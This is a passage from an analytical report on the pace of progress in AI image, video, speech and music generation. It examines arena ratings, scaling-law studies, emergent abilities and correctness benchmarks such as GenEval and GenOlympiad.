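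The February copy also includes older models. Google's Veo 2, from December 2024, has 1165 points, and Veo 3 with sound, from May 2025, has 1340. This gain of 175 points in five months is the biggest jump in the whole record, but nearly half of it comes from sound. The silent version of Veo 3 has 1256 points, so sound added 84 points, equivalent to winning 62% of votes against an otherwise identical silent model. Sound added 99 points for the cheaper Veo 3 Fast. On the board for videos that start from a supplied image, it added 66 to 77 points.

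Sound makes clips better, but a developer can add it only once. A curve that includes the arrival of sound will therefore overstate how fast the images were improving. The effect is about as large as either of the two steps of 2026.

Artificial Analysis deals with this by never pairing a silent clip with one that has sound. In an edition of its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from around May 2026, HappyHorse-1.0 and Seedance 2.0 were tied at 1,211, but on the silent board HappyHorse led by 84 points. Voters apparently preferred HappyHorse's pictures and Seedance's soundtrack. The treatment of sound may also explain why the American company Runway ranked so differently on two leaderboards. Runway (2025) announced that its Gen-4.5 model led the Artificial Analysis text-to-video ranking on 30 November 2025 with 1,247 points. The following March, Arena ranked Runway's only entry, presumably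 the same model, 18th.

### Speech and music

Speech has the longest history of any arena series. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, in an edition from about July 2026, rates 92 text-to-speech models, the oldest from 2016. Voters hear two voices read the same text and choose the more natural one.

The record text-to-speech score rose from 902 points for Google's WaveNet (2016) to 1026 for Microsoft's Azure Neural (2018). Over the next seven years it rose only 106 points, or about 15 a year, reaching 1102 with OpenAI's TTS-1 HD in November 2023 and 1132 with MiniMax's Speech 2.6 HD in October 2025. It then rose 97 points in nine months, a rate of nearly 130 a year, to 1229 for Simba 3.2 in July 2026.

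This looks like a real break in the trend in late 2025, on a scale that is already logarithmic. The margins of error, 12 to 16 points for the recent leaders, are much too small to explain it, but other factors might explain part of it. Nine months is a short time, and the jump to 1196 in January 2026 makes up most of the gain. The release dates of old services are also weak evidence of when they reached their rated quality, since a company can improve a voice without renaming it, and the arena can't have recorded Azure Neural in 2018. If later improvements inflated an early rating, the slow years would look slower than they were.

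The remaining doubt is that the board uses each provider's own voices, so a company can rise by hiring a more pleasant speaker. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a second arena that removes this advantage by having all the models clone the same professionally recorded voices, eight for English. If the late-2025 break also appears there, it will be much harder to attribute to the choice of voices.

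The leading speech models are close together. Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026) noted that only 24 points separated the top five on 3 June 2026, when an Alibaba model took first place with 1,219 points. With a gap that small, the best model would beat the fifth-best 53% of the time. This shows only that the companies are level with each other. They could all be improving quickly, and the record has risen by 10 points since then.

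Music has too few dated scores to fit any curve. On Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, three successive versions of Suno, a popular song generator, have 1065, 1137 and 1171 points. These gaps correspond to the second version winning 60% of votes against the first, and the third winning 55% against the second. The scores have margins of error between 14 and 20 points, so even that slowdown is in doubt. Suno v6's 1144 points on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* can't be compared with these scores, because that board rates songs with singing and sets its scale by a different model. Gains from an upgrade can also differ greatly between the two boards. The second version of Eleven Music scored 48 points more than the first on instrumental pieces and 3 more on songs with vocals.

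The voters may not hear all of the music, either. According to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the tracks last about three minutes, but a voter can choose after hearing ten seconds of each. A model that got better at keeping a song coherent to the end might therefore gain few votes from it.

### What else moves a rating

Ratings are relative, so a model's rating can change even when the model doesn't. GPT Image 1.5 lost 24 points in its first four weeks on Arena, as its votes rose from about 9,000 to 36,000. Older models' ratings are steadier. OpenAI's first Sora stayed between 1066 and 1071 from December 2025 to May 2026, while the number of video models on the board grew from 23 to 39. DALL·E 3 fell from 978 to 968 in six months. Drift of this size can make a comparison between two closely rated models unreliable or reverse a small monthly gain, but it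 can't produce jumps of 80 or 140 points.

A change in the rating scale distorts comparisons more. When *Image Generators in the Arena*, another DeepLearning.AI article, described the first Artificial Analysis image board, Midjourney v6 led 14 models with a rating of 1,176. The same model is now rated 874, and the new leader, GPT Image 2.5, is rated 1,195. A chart that used each leader's rating from its own time would show a gain of 19 points, but the gap between the two models on the current board is 321.

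Subtracting a constant doesn't always make old and new scores comparable. Artificial Analysis used to set its scale for video with sound by Seedance 1.5 Pro and now sets it by Kling 3.0, which had 1093 points on the old scale and has 1000 by definition on the new one. If nothing else had changed, every model would have dropped 93 points. But on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, the Fast version of LTX-2.3, an open model, dropped 140 points, from 976 to 836, while the Pro version dropped 73, from 958 to 885, and now ranks above Fast.

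Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* gives some likely reasons. The company now counts votes only from evaluators it has screened, not from the public. It uses 1,000 prompts that it wrote to separate the best models, and retires prompts that no longer separate them. This is sensible for choosing a model, but it hides one sign of an S-curve. If two models handle simple requests perfectly, voters will split evenly on them and the gap in points will close. Once the company replaces those requests with harder ones, the gap opens again. A steady rise in points may therefore mean steady progress on ever harder prompts, with little left to gain on the ones most people write.

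Careless voting has the opposite effect and shrinks the gaps between models. Suppose attentive voters would prefer model A 90% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 382 points. If a fifth of the votes are coin tosses, A wins only 82% of the time, and the gap falls to 263. To guard against this, Artificial Analysis gives about one in five matchups in its video arena an obvious answer and discards every vote from sessions that fail them. It also requires voters to watch eight seconds of each clip, and it equalizes the loudness so that no model wins by being louder. A gain of 100 points represents a different amount of progress on a strict arena than on a lax one, so the gains in images and speech can't be compared directly.

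The most serious criticism is that developers can optimize for the arena itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Arena's leaderboard for text models and found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that training on even a modest amount of arena data could improve a model's results on arena-style prompts by up to 112%. LMArena replied that any developer could test models before release, and that it kept collecting new votes on listed models.

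The reply is fairly strong on the private tests. If 27 equally good versions each have a margin of error of 14 points, the luckiest will score about 14 points too high on average, and new votes will gradually correct that. The reply is weaker on training, because new votes will still favour a model trained to suit arena voters' tastes. The study covered text, but makers of image models watch their ratings just as closely. In August 2026 Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) presented the new model's progress as "+79 Elo" over its predecessor and spoke of building a "hill-climbing machine for image generation". A gain of 79 points means that voters preferred the new pictures about 61% of the time. Their reason may have been correct lettering or richer colours, and the overall rating would be the same either way.

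## Controlled experiments on scale

A rating can't show why voters preferred a new model, because a company usually changes the training data, the size of the network and the method all at once between releases. A controlled experiment changes only the scale. Researchers train a series of models by the same recipe, from small to large, and measure how the error falls as training compute grows. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOPs. The formula they fit to the results is called a scaling law. It describes the effect of added compute alone, and researchers can turn it into a curve over time by assuming how fast compute grows.

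### Six models from one recipe

*ABRA* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used about ten times as much compute as the previous study of this kind for text-to-image models. The team works at Luma AI, which makes image and video generators, and published its results in August 2026. It trained six flow-matching models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on budgets from about 10^19 to 10^22 FLOPs. The models learned from captioned web pictures, mostly at 512 × 512 pixels. The network processes a picture of that size as a 32 × 32 grid, or 1,024 "image tokens".

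A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on few pictures or a small model on many. To find the best split, the team trained its models on up to 400 image tokens per parameter, recorded the error during training, and compared models at the points where they had used equal compute. The best results came at about 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. A model with a billion parameters should therefore be trained on nearly 200 million pictures. Doubling that ratio on the same compute budget raises the error by less than 0.5%, while using too few pictures per parameter raises it far more.

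The team then generated 25,000 to 50,000 images per model for each of several quality scores, including FID, CMMD, KID and CLIPScore. KID (Kernel Inception Distance) uses features from the same network as FID but, like CMMD, compares the two sets of images without assuming bell curves. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its caption, so it rises as models improve. Because guidance can shift these scores so much, the team searched for the best guidance setting for each model and score.

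All four scores followed the same formula:

$$M(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha} + F$$

Here *M* is the score, *C* is the training compute, and *F* is the floor that the score approaches as compute grows without limit. (For CLIPScore, the sign flips and the score rises towards a ceiling.) The difference *M* − *F* is the removable error, the part that more compute can remove. Each doubling of compute multiplies this error by $2^{-\alpha}$, whatever the starting budget.

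The team couldn't estimate a floor for KID from the data, so they fitted the formula without one. The appendix gives an exponent α of about 0.11, which means that a thousand times as much compute cuts KID by 53%.

The appendix also gives exponents for the training loss, which is the model's average squared error in separating pictures from noise. Even a perfect model would make some error, because many pictures could have produced the same noisy one. Without the 60-million-parameter model, which the team considers an outlier, α is 0.014 and the floor is 0.005. With it, α is 0.037 and the floor is 0.387.

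These two laws predict almost the same losses, though they look different. They give 0.596 and 0.597 at 10^22 FLOPs, and 0.524 and 0.536 at ten thousand times that budget. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence of how fast the total error falls but very little evidence of how much of it can ever be removed. The FID trend over time had the same problem, because the choice of floor determined whether progress looked steady or accelerating.

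A small percentage change in loss can also accompany a large change in image quality. Between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOPs, the fitted loss falls by 6%, while KID falls by about 40%.

The exact formula should be treated with some caution. Without the smallest model, only five sizes remain, and a formula with three adjustable constants will fit almost any smooth curve through five points. The KID fit is decent but not tight (R² = 0.90). The best ratio of tokens to parameters for a given compute budget also varies by score, from 153 for CLIPScore to 294 for CMMD. The team studied only the first stage of training, whereas commercial developers later tune their models to people's tastes.

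The evidence for smoothness is stronger, and nothing in the series resembles a sudden jump. When the team rescaled the loss curves of the three smallest models, the curves matched for most of training, to within the variation caused by random seeds.

### From compute to time

Suppose compute grows exponentially, so that $C = C_0 e^{gt}$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$M - F = A\,C_0^{-\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha g t}$$

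The removable error decays exponentially at the rate *αg*. It shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's reduction is smaller than the last.

The table assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, a round number for illustration. The first exponent, 0.3, is also illustrative. The second is ABRA's exponent for KID.

| Year | Removable error, α = 0.3 | Gain that year | Removable error, α = 0.11 | Gain that year |
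|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 66 | 34 | 86 | 14 |
| 2 | 44 | 22 | 74 | 12 |
| 3 | 29 | 15 | 63 | 10 |

The error halves every 1.7 years with the illustrative exponent and every 4.5 years with the fitted one. In both cases the first year brings the largest gain, and neither curve bends sharply upward.

With α at 0.11, keeping the gain at 14 points a year would require compute to grow by a larger factor each year: fourfold in the first, about fivefold in the second, sevenfold in the third and thirteenfold in the fourth.

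All of this is consistent with exponential progress, because quality grows exponentially if we define it as 1 divided by the removable error. The α = 0.3 column then becomes 1, 1.5, 2.3 and 3.5. We can't determine from the experiment which of the two units to use.

The fitted exponent also gives a rough idea of how much of the historical improvement came from scale. The best FID on ImageNet fell by about 23% a year. With an exponent of 0.11, scale alone would produce that pace only if compute grew almost elevenfold a year. This suggests that new methods accounted for much of the improvement, though the comparison is loose because FID and KID aren't interchangeable and the ImageNet models differ from Luma's.

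### Other studies of images and video

Peebles and Xie found in 2022 that diffusion transformers with more compute per image got better FIDs. In *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (2024), Liang, He and colleagues used smaller training runs to predict the results of a larger one. They trained text-to-image models on budgets from 10^17 to 6 × 10^18 FLOPs and fitted the loss as $L = 2.3943\,C^{-0.0273}$, where $C$ is the training compute. They then trained a model of nearly a billion parameters with 250 times the largest budget, and its loss closely matched the prediction. FID, computed from CLIP's features instead of Inception's, also followed a power law that predicted the large model's result.

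This is better evidence than a close fit, because the large run could have missed the prediction. But it doesn't establish how low the loss can go. The formula has no floor, so it implies that enough compute would bring the loss to zero, which is impossible for the reason given above. Omitting the floor makes little difference over a factor of 250 but could matter a great deal over a factor of a million.

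The two image studies also disagree on how to divide a training budget between model size and data. Liang and colleagues found that model size should grow somewhat faster than the amount of data, while Chickering and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Chickering and colleagues argue that the older rule leaves very large models short of data. If they are right, a developer who followed that rule would see progress slow for lack of data, even if image quality had not reached a limit.

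*Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) deals with the floor more directly by estimating the lowest possible loss from the data, subtracting it, and fitting a power law to the rest. The fitted exponent is 0.014, above a floor of 0.015. The paper weights the loss in its own way, so the exponent probably matches one of ABRA's two by coincidence.

*On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) measures prompt-following with TIFA, the share of automated questions about an image's content that are answered correctly. It reports that TIFA grows as $0.47\,C^{0.02}$, where *C* is compute in billions of operations. If compute grows fourfold a year, the score grows exponentially, at 2.8% a year. Extrapolating the formula would put the score above 100% at around 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs, so growth must slow before then. The paper presents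 the formula only as an approximation within a range.

For video, the main study is by Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*. Several of them work at Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the Kling video models. Their law separates the number of training tokens, *T*, from the number of parameters, *N*:

$$L = \left(\frac{T_c}{T}\right)^{0.2917} + \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.3188} + 0.4856$$

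The constants $T_c$ and $N_c$ (0.0373 and 0.0082 in the paper's units) only set the scale. The first term is the error from too little data, the second is the error from too small a model, and the third is the floor. The team fitted the law to models of up to 260 million parameters and tested it on two larger models, with 0.72 and 1.07 billion parameters. The predictions were off by 0.15% and 0.03%.

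Spending more compute on video means raising both *T* and *N*. If a developer splits the budget between them optimally, the removable loss falls roughly as $C^{-0.15}$. If compute grew fourfold each year, a removable loss of 100 would fall to 81 after one year, 66 after two and 53 after three.

| Study | Measure | Exponent α | Floor | Annual fall in removable error if compute grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
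| Chickering and colleagues | KID | 0.11 | None fitted | 14% |
| Chickering and colleagues, without smallest model | Image loss | 0.014 | 0.005 | 1.9% |
| Chickering and colleagues, with smallest model | Image loss | 0.037 | 0.387 | 5.0% |
| Liang and colleagues | Image loss | 0.027 | None fitted | 3.7% |
| *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* | Image loss | 0.014 | 0.015 | 1.9% |
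| Yin and colleagues | Video loss | About 0.15 | 0.486 | 19% |

The last column does not show that video improves ten times as fast as images. A high floor leaves less error to remove, so the same drop in total loss is a larger percentage of that error. The studies also use different data and weight the loss differently, though their curves have the same shape.

The video law also comes from short, low-resolution clips. According to the supplement to the published version, *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025), each clip had 17 frames of 256 × 256 pixels, which is less than a second of ordinary footage. Yin and colleagues warn that the law may need refitting for larger models and higher resolutions. They measured only loss, because they knew of no standard metric for video quality, so their formula doesn't predict how much better a clip would look.

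### Sound

Scaling studies of audio generation are rarer. *MeanAudio* (2025), which presents a fast text-to-sound generator, found that more data and a larger network each improved quality, but two comparisons are too few to establish a scaling law. The most thorough study is *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026). Its models turn speech into a string of short sound units and predict the next one, as a language model predicts the next piece of a word. The team trained 64 models with compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs and found that, as budgets grow, the best amount of data grows 1.6 times as fast as the best model size on a logarithmic scale.

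The team then trained four final models with more compute, each on 500 billion tokens. Because the amount of data was fixed, compute rose in proportion to the number of parameters, about thirtyfold from the smallest model to the largest.

| Parameters | Word errors in generated speech | Similarity to the target voice | Acoustic test (Salmon) | Text test (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 11.2% | 0.500 | 70.0% | 28.7% |
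| 600 million | 7.6% | 0.555 | 70.1% | 35.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 6.9% | 0.560 | 70.6% | 44.5% |
| 4 billion | 6.1% | 0.560 | 70.4% | 52.6% |

Word errors fall by 3.6 percentage points between the two smallest models, then by 0.7 and 0.8 points at the two later steps. Voice similarity stops improving at 1.7 billion parameters. Scores barely change on the Salmon test, which checks whether a model detects acoustic inconsistencies such as a change of speaker. Manakul and colleagues suspect that the way they convert sound into units, or the quality of the recordings, limits this skill more than the size of the network does. If so, the plateau comes from their method, and a better converter could improve the scores more than a larger network would.

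The last column shows the opposite pattern. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a written passage. Each doubling in size added 3.3 points between the first two models, 5.8 between the next two and 6.6 between the last two. The paper calls these gains "exponential". They do accelerate, but the scores start close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the lower half of an S-curve accelerates too. HellaSwag also measures knowledge of text. For sound, the team reports no strong abilities that emerged from scale alone.

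### What chess adds

Computer chess is a much older example of exponential inputs producing nearly linear gains in a rating. In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that computing power had grown by about 60% a year since the 1980s, and that chess algorithms had also improved exponentially. Yet the Elo rating of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years. Felten used the example against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. If designing machines is like playing chess, he argued, exponential gains in intelligence might bring only linear gains in the designs.

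We would expect a straight line from a scaling law if a model's strength in head-to-head contests is proportional to some power of 1 divided by its removable error. Removable error is a power of compute, so strength would be too. A rating is the logarithm of strength, so every tenfold increase in compute would add the same number of points. If compute grows exponentially, the rating would then rise linearly. The assumption about strength isn't guaranteed to hold, but it would explain why the image records lie near a straight line.

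Felten's phrase "merely linear" depends on treating Elo as the natural unit, because the same record is exponential when converted to odds. The chess record therefore can't settle the argument about AI media, but it does show that each equal step up the rating scale required multiplying the inputs again.

The comparison with chess is loose, because chess programs spend most of their computing power searching through moves during play, whereas these scaling laws concern training. Chess also has an objective winner, while viewers can disagree about how good a video is.

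### What could still produce a jump

All these curves hold the method fixed and assume that compute grows at a steady rate. Either assumption can fail.

A new method usually reduces the compute needed to reach a given result. If it needs only a tenth of the FLOPs and the exponent is 0.11, a developer who keeps compute unchanged sees the removable error drop at once by 22%, as much as 1.7 years of fourfold annual growth in compute would have achieved. On a logarithmic axis, the line steps down and then continues at its old slope. The slope becomes steeper only if a method raises α or if a series of such compute reductions arrives faster than before. A method that lowers the floor makes it possible to remove errors that no amount of compute could have removed before.

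A surge in spending does speed up improvement. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year for two years and then tenfold a year for the next two. With an exponent of 0.11, the removable error falls from 100 to 86, 74, 57 and then 44, so the annual gains are 14, 12, 17 and 13. This would be a true trend break, but the gains would start shrinking again after one year.

### Abilities that appear at scale

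Smooth improvement in average error might also hide abilities that appear suddenly. The best-known case for this comes from language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collects dozens of examples. In simple arithmetic, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted this rise.

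In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the scoring can create the jump. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit unless every digit is right. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose gradually with size. They also produced the effect on purpose in networks that reconstruct small images. Average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but when they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed threshold, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

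For example, suppose an image model draws a sign with 50 letters, each independently, and its error rate per letter halves with each generation, from 16% to 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. The share of signs without a mistake then rises from 0.02% to 1.5%, 13%, 36% and 61%. Perfect signs seem to appear suddenly, even though the letter error rate decays exponentially and falls by fewer percentage points each time.

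The earlier result, that a scaling law has no upward bend, holds for the removable error but not for every measure calculated from it. For a shop that needs a correctly spelled sign, pass-or-fail is the right way to score, and the jump is real. But the jump doesn't mean that the model has begun to learn faster, and anyone who tracked the accuracy of individual letters would have expected it. The pass rate also has to level off as it nears 100%.

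Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many reported jumps in performance depend on the scoring, but some may not. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026), a study of models that match recordings with descriptions, offers a possible example. Scores on speech barely improved until training reached about 10^18 FLOPs and then began to rise, while scores on music and other sounds rose without this delay. However, these models recognize sound instead of generating it, and a benchmark too hard for small models would produce the same pattern.

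A diffusion model trained on very few pictures copies them, while one trained on many produces new pictures. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified mathematical model in which this switch happens all at once, at a critical number of training pictures. When the researchers trained networks of four sizes on sets of 10 to 100,000 ImageNet pictures, the switch was gradual and stretched over more than a tenfold range of data. They could account for this by assuming that networks stop memorizing different parts of the data at different points, so that many small switches combine into a gradual one. The same may be true of visual quality, which depends on hands, faces, lettering, shadows and much else. Even if each of these improved abruptly, average quality might improve gradually.

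### MAGI-2

The most recent claim of unplanned abilities in a video model comes from *MAGI-2* (2026), in which the Chinese start-up Sand.ai announced its new model on 24 November 2026. Three months earlier it had released *MAGI-2 Preview*, a smaller model with the same basic design, so comparing the two comes closer to an experiment on scale than most commercial releases do. The number of parameters active at any moment rose from about 6 billion to about 28 billion, a factor of 4.7. The training data roughly tripled, to 4 trillion tokens. Together, these increases imply about 14 times the training compute.

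The average rating over four tasks on the Artificial Analysis video arena rose by 152 points, from 998.5 to 1150.3, so voters should prefer the new model about 71% of the time. Sand.ai describes this as a "step-change in human preference" but reports "steady drops" in loss. The two descriptions are compatible because a 14-fold increase in compute over three months is itself a very large step.

If scale produced the whole gain, each tenfold increase in compute added about 130 points, so fourfold annual growth in compute would add about 80 points a year. The best image models on Artificial Analysis and the best video models on Arena have improved about twice as fast. This comparison mixes different leaderboards and rests on a single pair of models, but like the FID record, it suggests that better methods made a large contribution.

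But scale probably didn't produce the whole gain. Sand.ai also changed the post-training, which tunes a trained network towards results that people like, and added a separate stage that enlarges the video to 1080p. Sharper pictures and more attractive lighting can win votes even if the underlying model hasn't improved. To separate the effects, the company would have to enter both models in the arena with the same post-training and enlargement, or with neither.

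The claimed new abilities are harder to assess. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) that MAGI-2 solved a 9 × 9 sudoku in a demonstration by filling in the numbers on screen. Its input was an instruction and a picture of the puzzle, and no language model calculated the answer. Another clip included camera angles and cuts that the prompt hadn't specified. Sand.ai says it hadn't explicitly trained the model for such behaviours.

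A demonstration shows that the model can solve a sudoku at least once, but not how often it succeeds. To claim that the ability appeared with scale, we would also need the preview model's results on the same puzzles. Sudoku is another clear case of pass-or-fail scoring. A typical puzzle has around 50 empty squares and one wrong number makes the whole solution wrong, so the arithmetic is the same as for the sign with 50 letters. Counting correct squares for both models would show whether the ability had improved suddenly.

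量子位 also reports that the reasoning the model showed after the first stage of training became harder to trigger once Sand.ai tuned it for looks. Tuning that wins votes in an arena can therefore make other abilities harder to use, and a preference rating wouldn't show the loss.

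## Tests of whether the output is correct

Voters may prefer a picture that shows the wrong thing, and tuning a model for votes can weaken its other abilities, as apparently happened with MAGI-2. A correctness test can reveal such a loss. The evaluator requests something easy to check, such as four clocks or a ball rolling into a row of dominoes, and gives no credit for good looks. Most scores are percentages, so they can't grow exponentially for long, but they are easy to interpret. "93% of the pictures show what the prompt asked for" would mean the same in any year if the marking stayed equally accurate, but the accuracy of the marking changed on the best-known image test.

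### GenEval and GenEval 2

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests image generators with 553 short prompts of six kinds: one object, two objects, two to four copies of an object, an object in a given colour, two objects in given positions, and two objects in different colours. A detection program draws a box around each object it recognizes in the picture. To check the number of objects, the test counts the boxes, ignoring detections with less than 90% confidence. To check positions, it compares the centres of two boxes, which must be a minimum distance apart. To check a colour, it cuts out the object, greys the background and uses the CLIP network to find the colour name that fits best. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement in the prompt, and the overall score is the average of the pass rates for the six kinds of prompt.

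In 2023 the program agreed with human judges on 83% of pictures, while two human judges agreed with each other on 88%. The best model, IF-XL, scored 61%. No model got more than 15% of the position prompts right, or more than 35% of the two-colour prompts.

Scores then rose fast. *Echo-4o* (2025) reported 89% in August 2025, and *RAISE* (2026) reported 94% the following March. RAISE revises its picture repeatedly and checks it with tools, so some of its lead comes from extra attempts. Still, the share of failures fell from 39% to 6% in about two and a half years, which leaves little room for higher scores on this test.

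Models were closer to a perfect score on this test than those results indicate. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) had three people judge each test picture from eight models, collecting over 23,000 judgments. It also introduced a harder test and had people judge the same models on half of it. The table shows the results, in percent, when the prompts were not rewritten.

| Model | Released | GenEval, program | GenEval, people | GenEval 2, single details | GenEval 2, whole prompts |
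|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Dec 2022 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 33.7 | 2.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Jul 2023 | 53.5 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Jun 2024 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 64.5 | 14.0 |
| FLUX.1 dev | Aug 2024 | 62.9 | 73.1 | 67.0 | 15.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Oct 2024 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 67.8 | 14.3 |
| BAGEL | May 2025 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 71.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-Image | Aug 2025 | 81.4 | 92.4 | 82.0 | 26.8 |
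| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Aug 2025 | 75.4 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 31.0 |

The program's scores are within about three points of people's scores for the two oldest models. By 2025, the program's scores are 9 to 18 points too low. It was trained to recognize objects on an older collection of photographs, and it misjudges some pictures from newer models. For example, a correct picture of a suitcase under a table may fail because the boxes marking the two objects overlap. Kamath and colleagues call this "benchmark drift".

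Drift changes the apparent rate of progress. When people judged the output, the lowest failure rate fell from 57.5% to 6.9% in 32 months, halving about every ten months. The rate halved only about every twenty months when the program scored the output.

Other audits also found the program unreliable. *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 pictures that the program had failed, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. In *SANEval* (2026), four people rated 500 pictures from 1 to 5, and GenEval's scores had almost no correlation with their ratings (−0.03). The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because SANEval's own scoring method had a correlation of only 0.22, and half that when the researchers stopped rounding the average ratings. Still, the last few points of GenEval's automatic score probably depend more on the program than on the pictures.

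Many image services have a language model expand the prompt before the image model uses it. With expanded prompts, FLUX.1 dev satisfied the human judges 95.3% of the time in August 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image reached 96.7% a year later. Scores on the same test rose steadily into 2025 without expansion but plateaued from 2024 with it. The scores with expansion better reflect what users could get, since they had the language model's help.

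GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten details that must all be right. A detail is an object, a number, an attribute such as "metal", or a relation such as "chasing". Qwen-Image with expanded prompts had the best score on whole prompts, 35.8%, and got 85.3% of individual details right. If the chances multiply, as with the sign with 50 letters, a model with that accuracy per detail would succeed on 62% of prompts with three details and 20% of prompts with ten. Its average over the whole test would be 38%, close to the measured score. To reach 90% on whole prompts, a model would need to get about 98.4% of details right, which means cutting the error rate per detail to about a ninth of Qwen-Image's.

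The last two columns of the table come from the same pictures and judges, but they could be read as showing opposite trends. Accuracy on single details rose by 51 points over the period, mostly before mid-2024, which looks like the upper part of an S-curve. Accuracy on whole prompts rose from 2.5% to 31%, with half of that gain in the last few months, which looks like accelerating growth.

Scores on GenEval 2 are also rising fast. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) reported 84.3 on the test's automatic scale in October 2026, up from 44.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image ten months earlier. The new system can make up to five attempts or corrections per picture, and the automatic scale is lenient. It takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that each detail is right, so a picture with nine details that are certainly right and one with a 1% chance of being right still scores 0.63, though a human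 judge would fail it. The system is much better than its predecessors, but 84.3 doesn't mean that 84% of its pictures are correct.

### Text inside images

Misspelled words in an image are easy to notice, so lettering is a common informal test of image models. The best dated comparison is *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), which tested more than 20 image models in autumn 2026 on the same 801 prompts, chosen to be difficult for the best models. One of its nine categories is text, where one prompt asks for a printed page of twelve rhyming lines that all end in "-ation". A vision model marks the relevant parts of each picture and an ordinary program checks them. On a sample of 365 questions, the results matched people's judgments 95% of the time.

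| Model | Released | Text prompts fully correct | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | Aug 2024 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Oct 2024 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT Image 1 | Apr 2025 | 11.4% | 20.1% |
| Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) | Aug 2025 | 7.8% | 13.5% |
| Nano Banana Pro | Nov 2025 | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | Dec 2025 | 10.1% | 19.8% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Feb 2026 | 19.5% | 28.5% |
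| GPT Image 2 | Apr 2026 | 20.8% | 32.8% |
| GPT Image 2.5 | By Sep 2026 | 30.4% | 41.8% |

Text rendering has improved fast since 2024, though not smoothly. OpenAI's score tripled between the end of 2025 and September 2026, but Google's Nano Banana Pro had already scored higher, and none of the later image models in the study has beaten it. So the best score from any model made one big jump and then stayed flat for ten months, even though OpenAI's progress accelerated in 2026.

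The study probably understates the improvement somewhat. When the vision model couldn't locate the relevant objects or lettering, Hu and colleagues dropped the prompt for that image model. Weak models lost the most prompts this way, and many of the dropped pictures were presumably bad.

These prompts also test more than lettering. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote the prompts for GPT Image 2.5, the share of text pictures that were fully correct rose from 30.4% to 62.2%. The image model could evidently draw much of the text once the language model had worked out what the text should be.

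Spelling was close to perfect on ordinary requests much earlier. Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that 4o Image Gen, the ChatGPT feature behind GPT Image 1, rendered text almost perfectly in the pictures that people asked for online. Essentially the same model gets only 11.4% in the table, where the requests are more demanding.

### Abilities that older tests leave out

That finding comes from ECHO, a project that builds tests from social media posts. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (Ge, Luo and colleagues, 2026), in its version for the 2026 ICLR conference, draws on more than 35,000 prompts collected from posts about 4o Image Gen. A language model discarded irrelevant posts and pieced together prompts that users had spread over several replies or posted as screenshots. For the test, the researchers checked a sample by hand and kept about 850 requests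 for new pictures and 710 for edits to existing ones.

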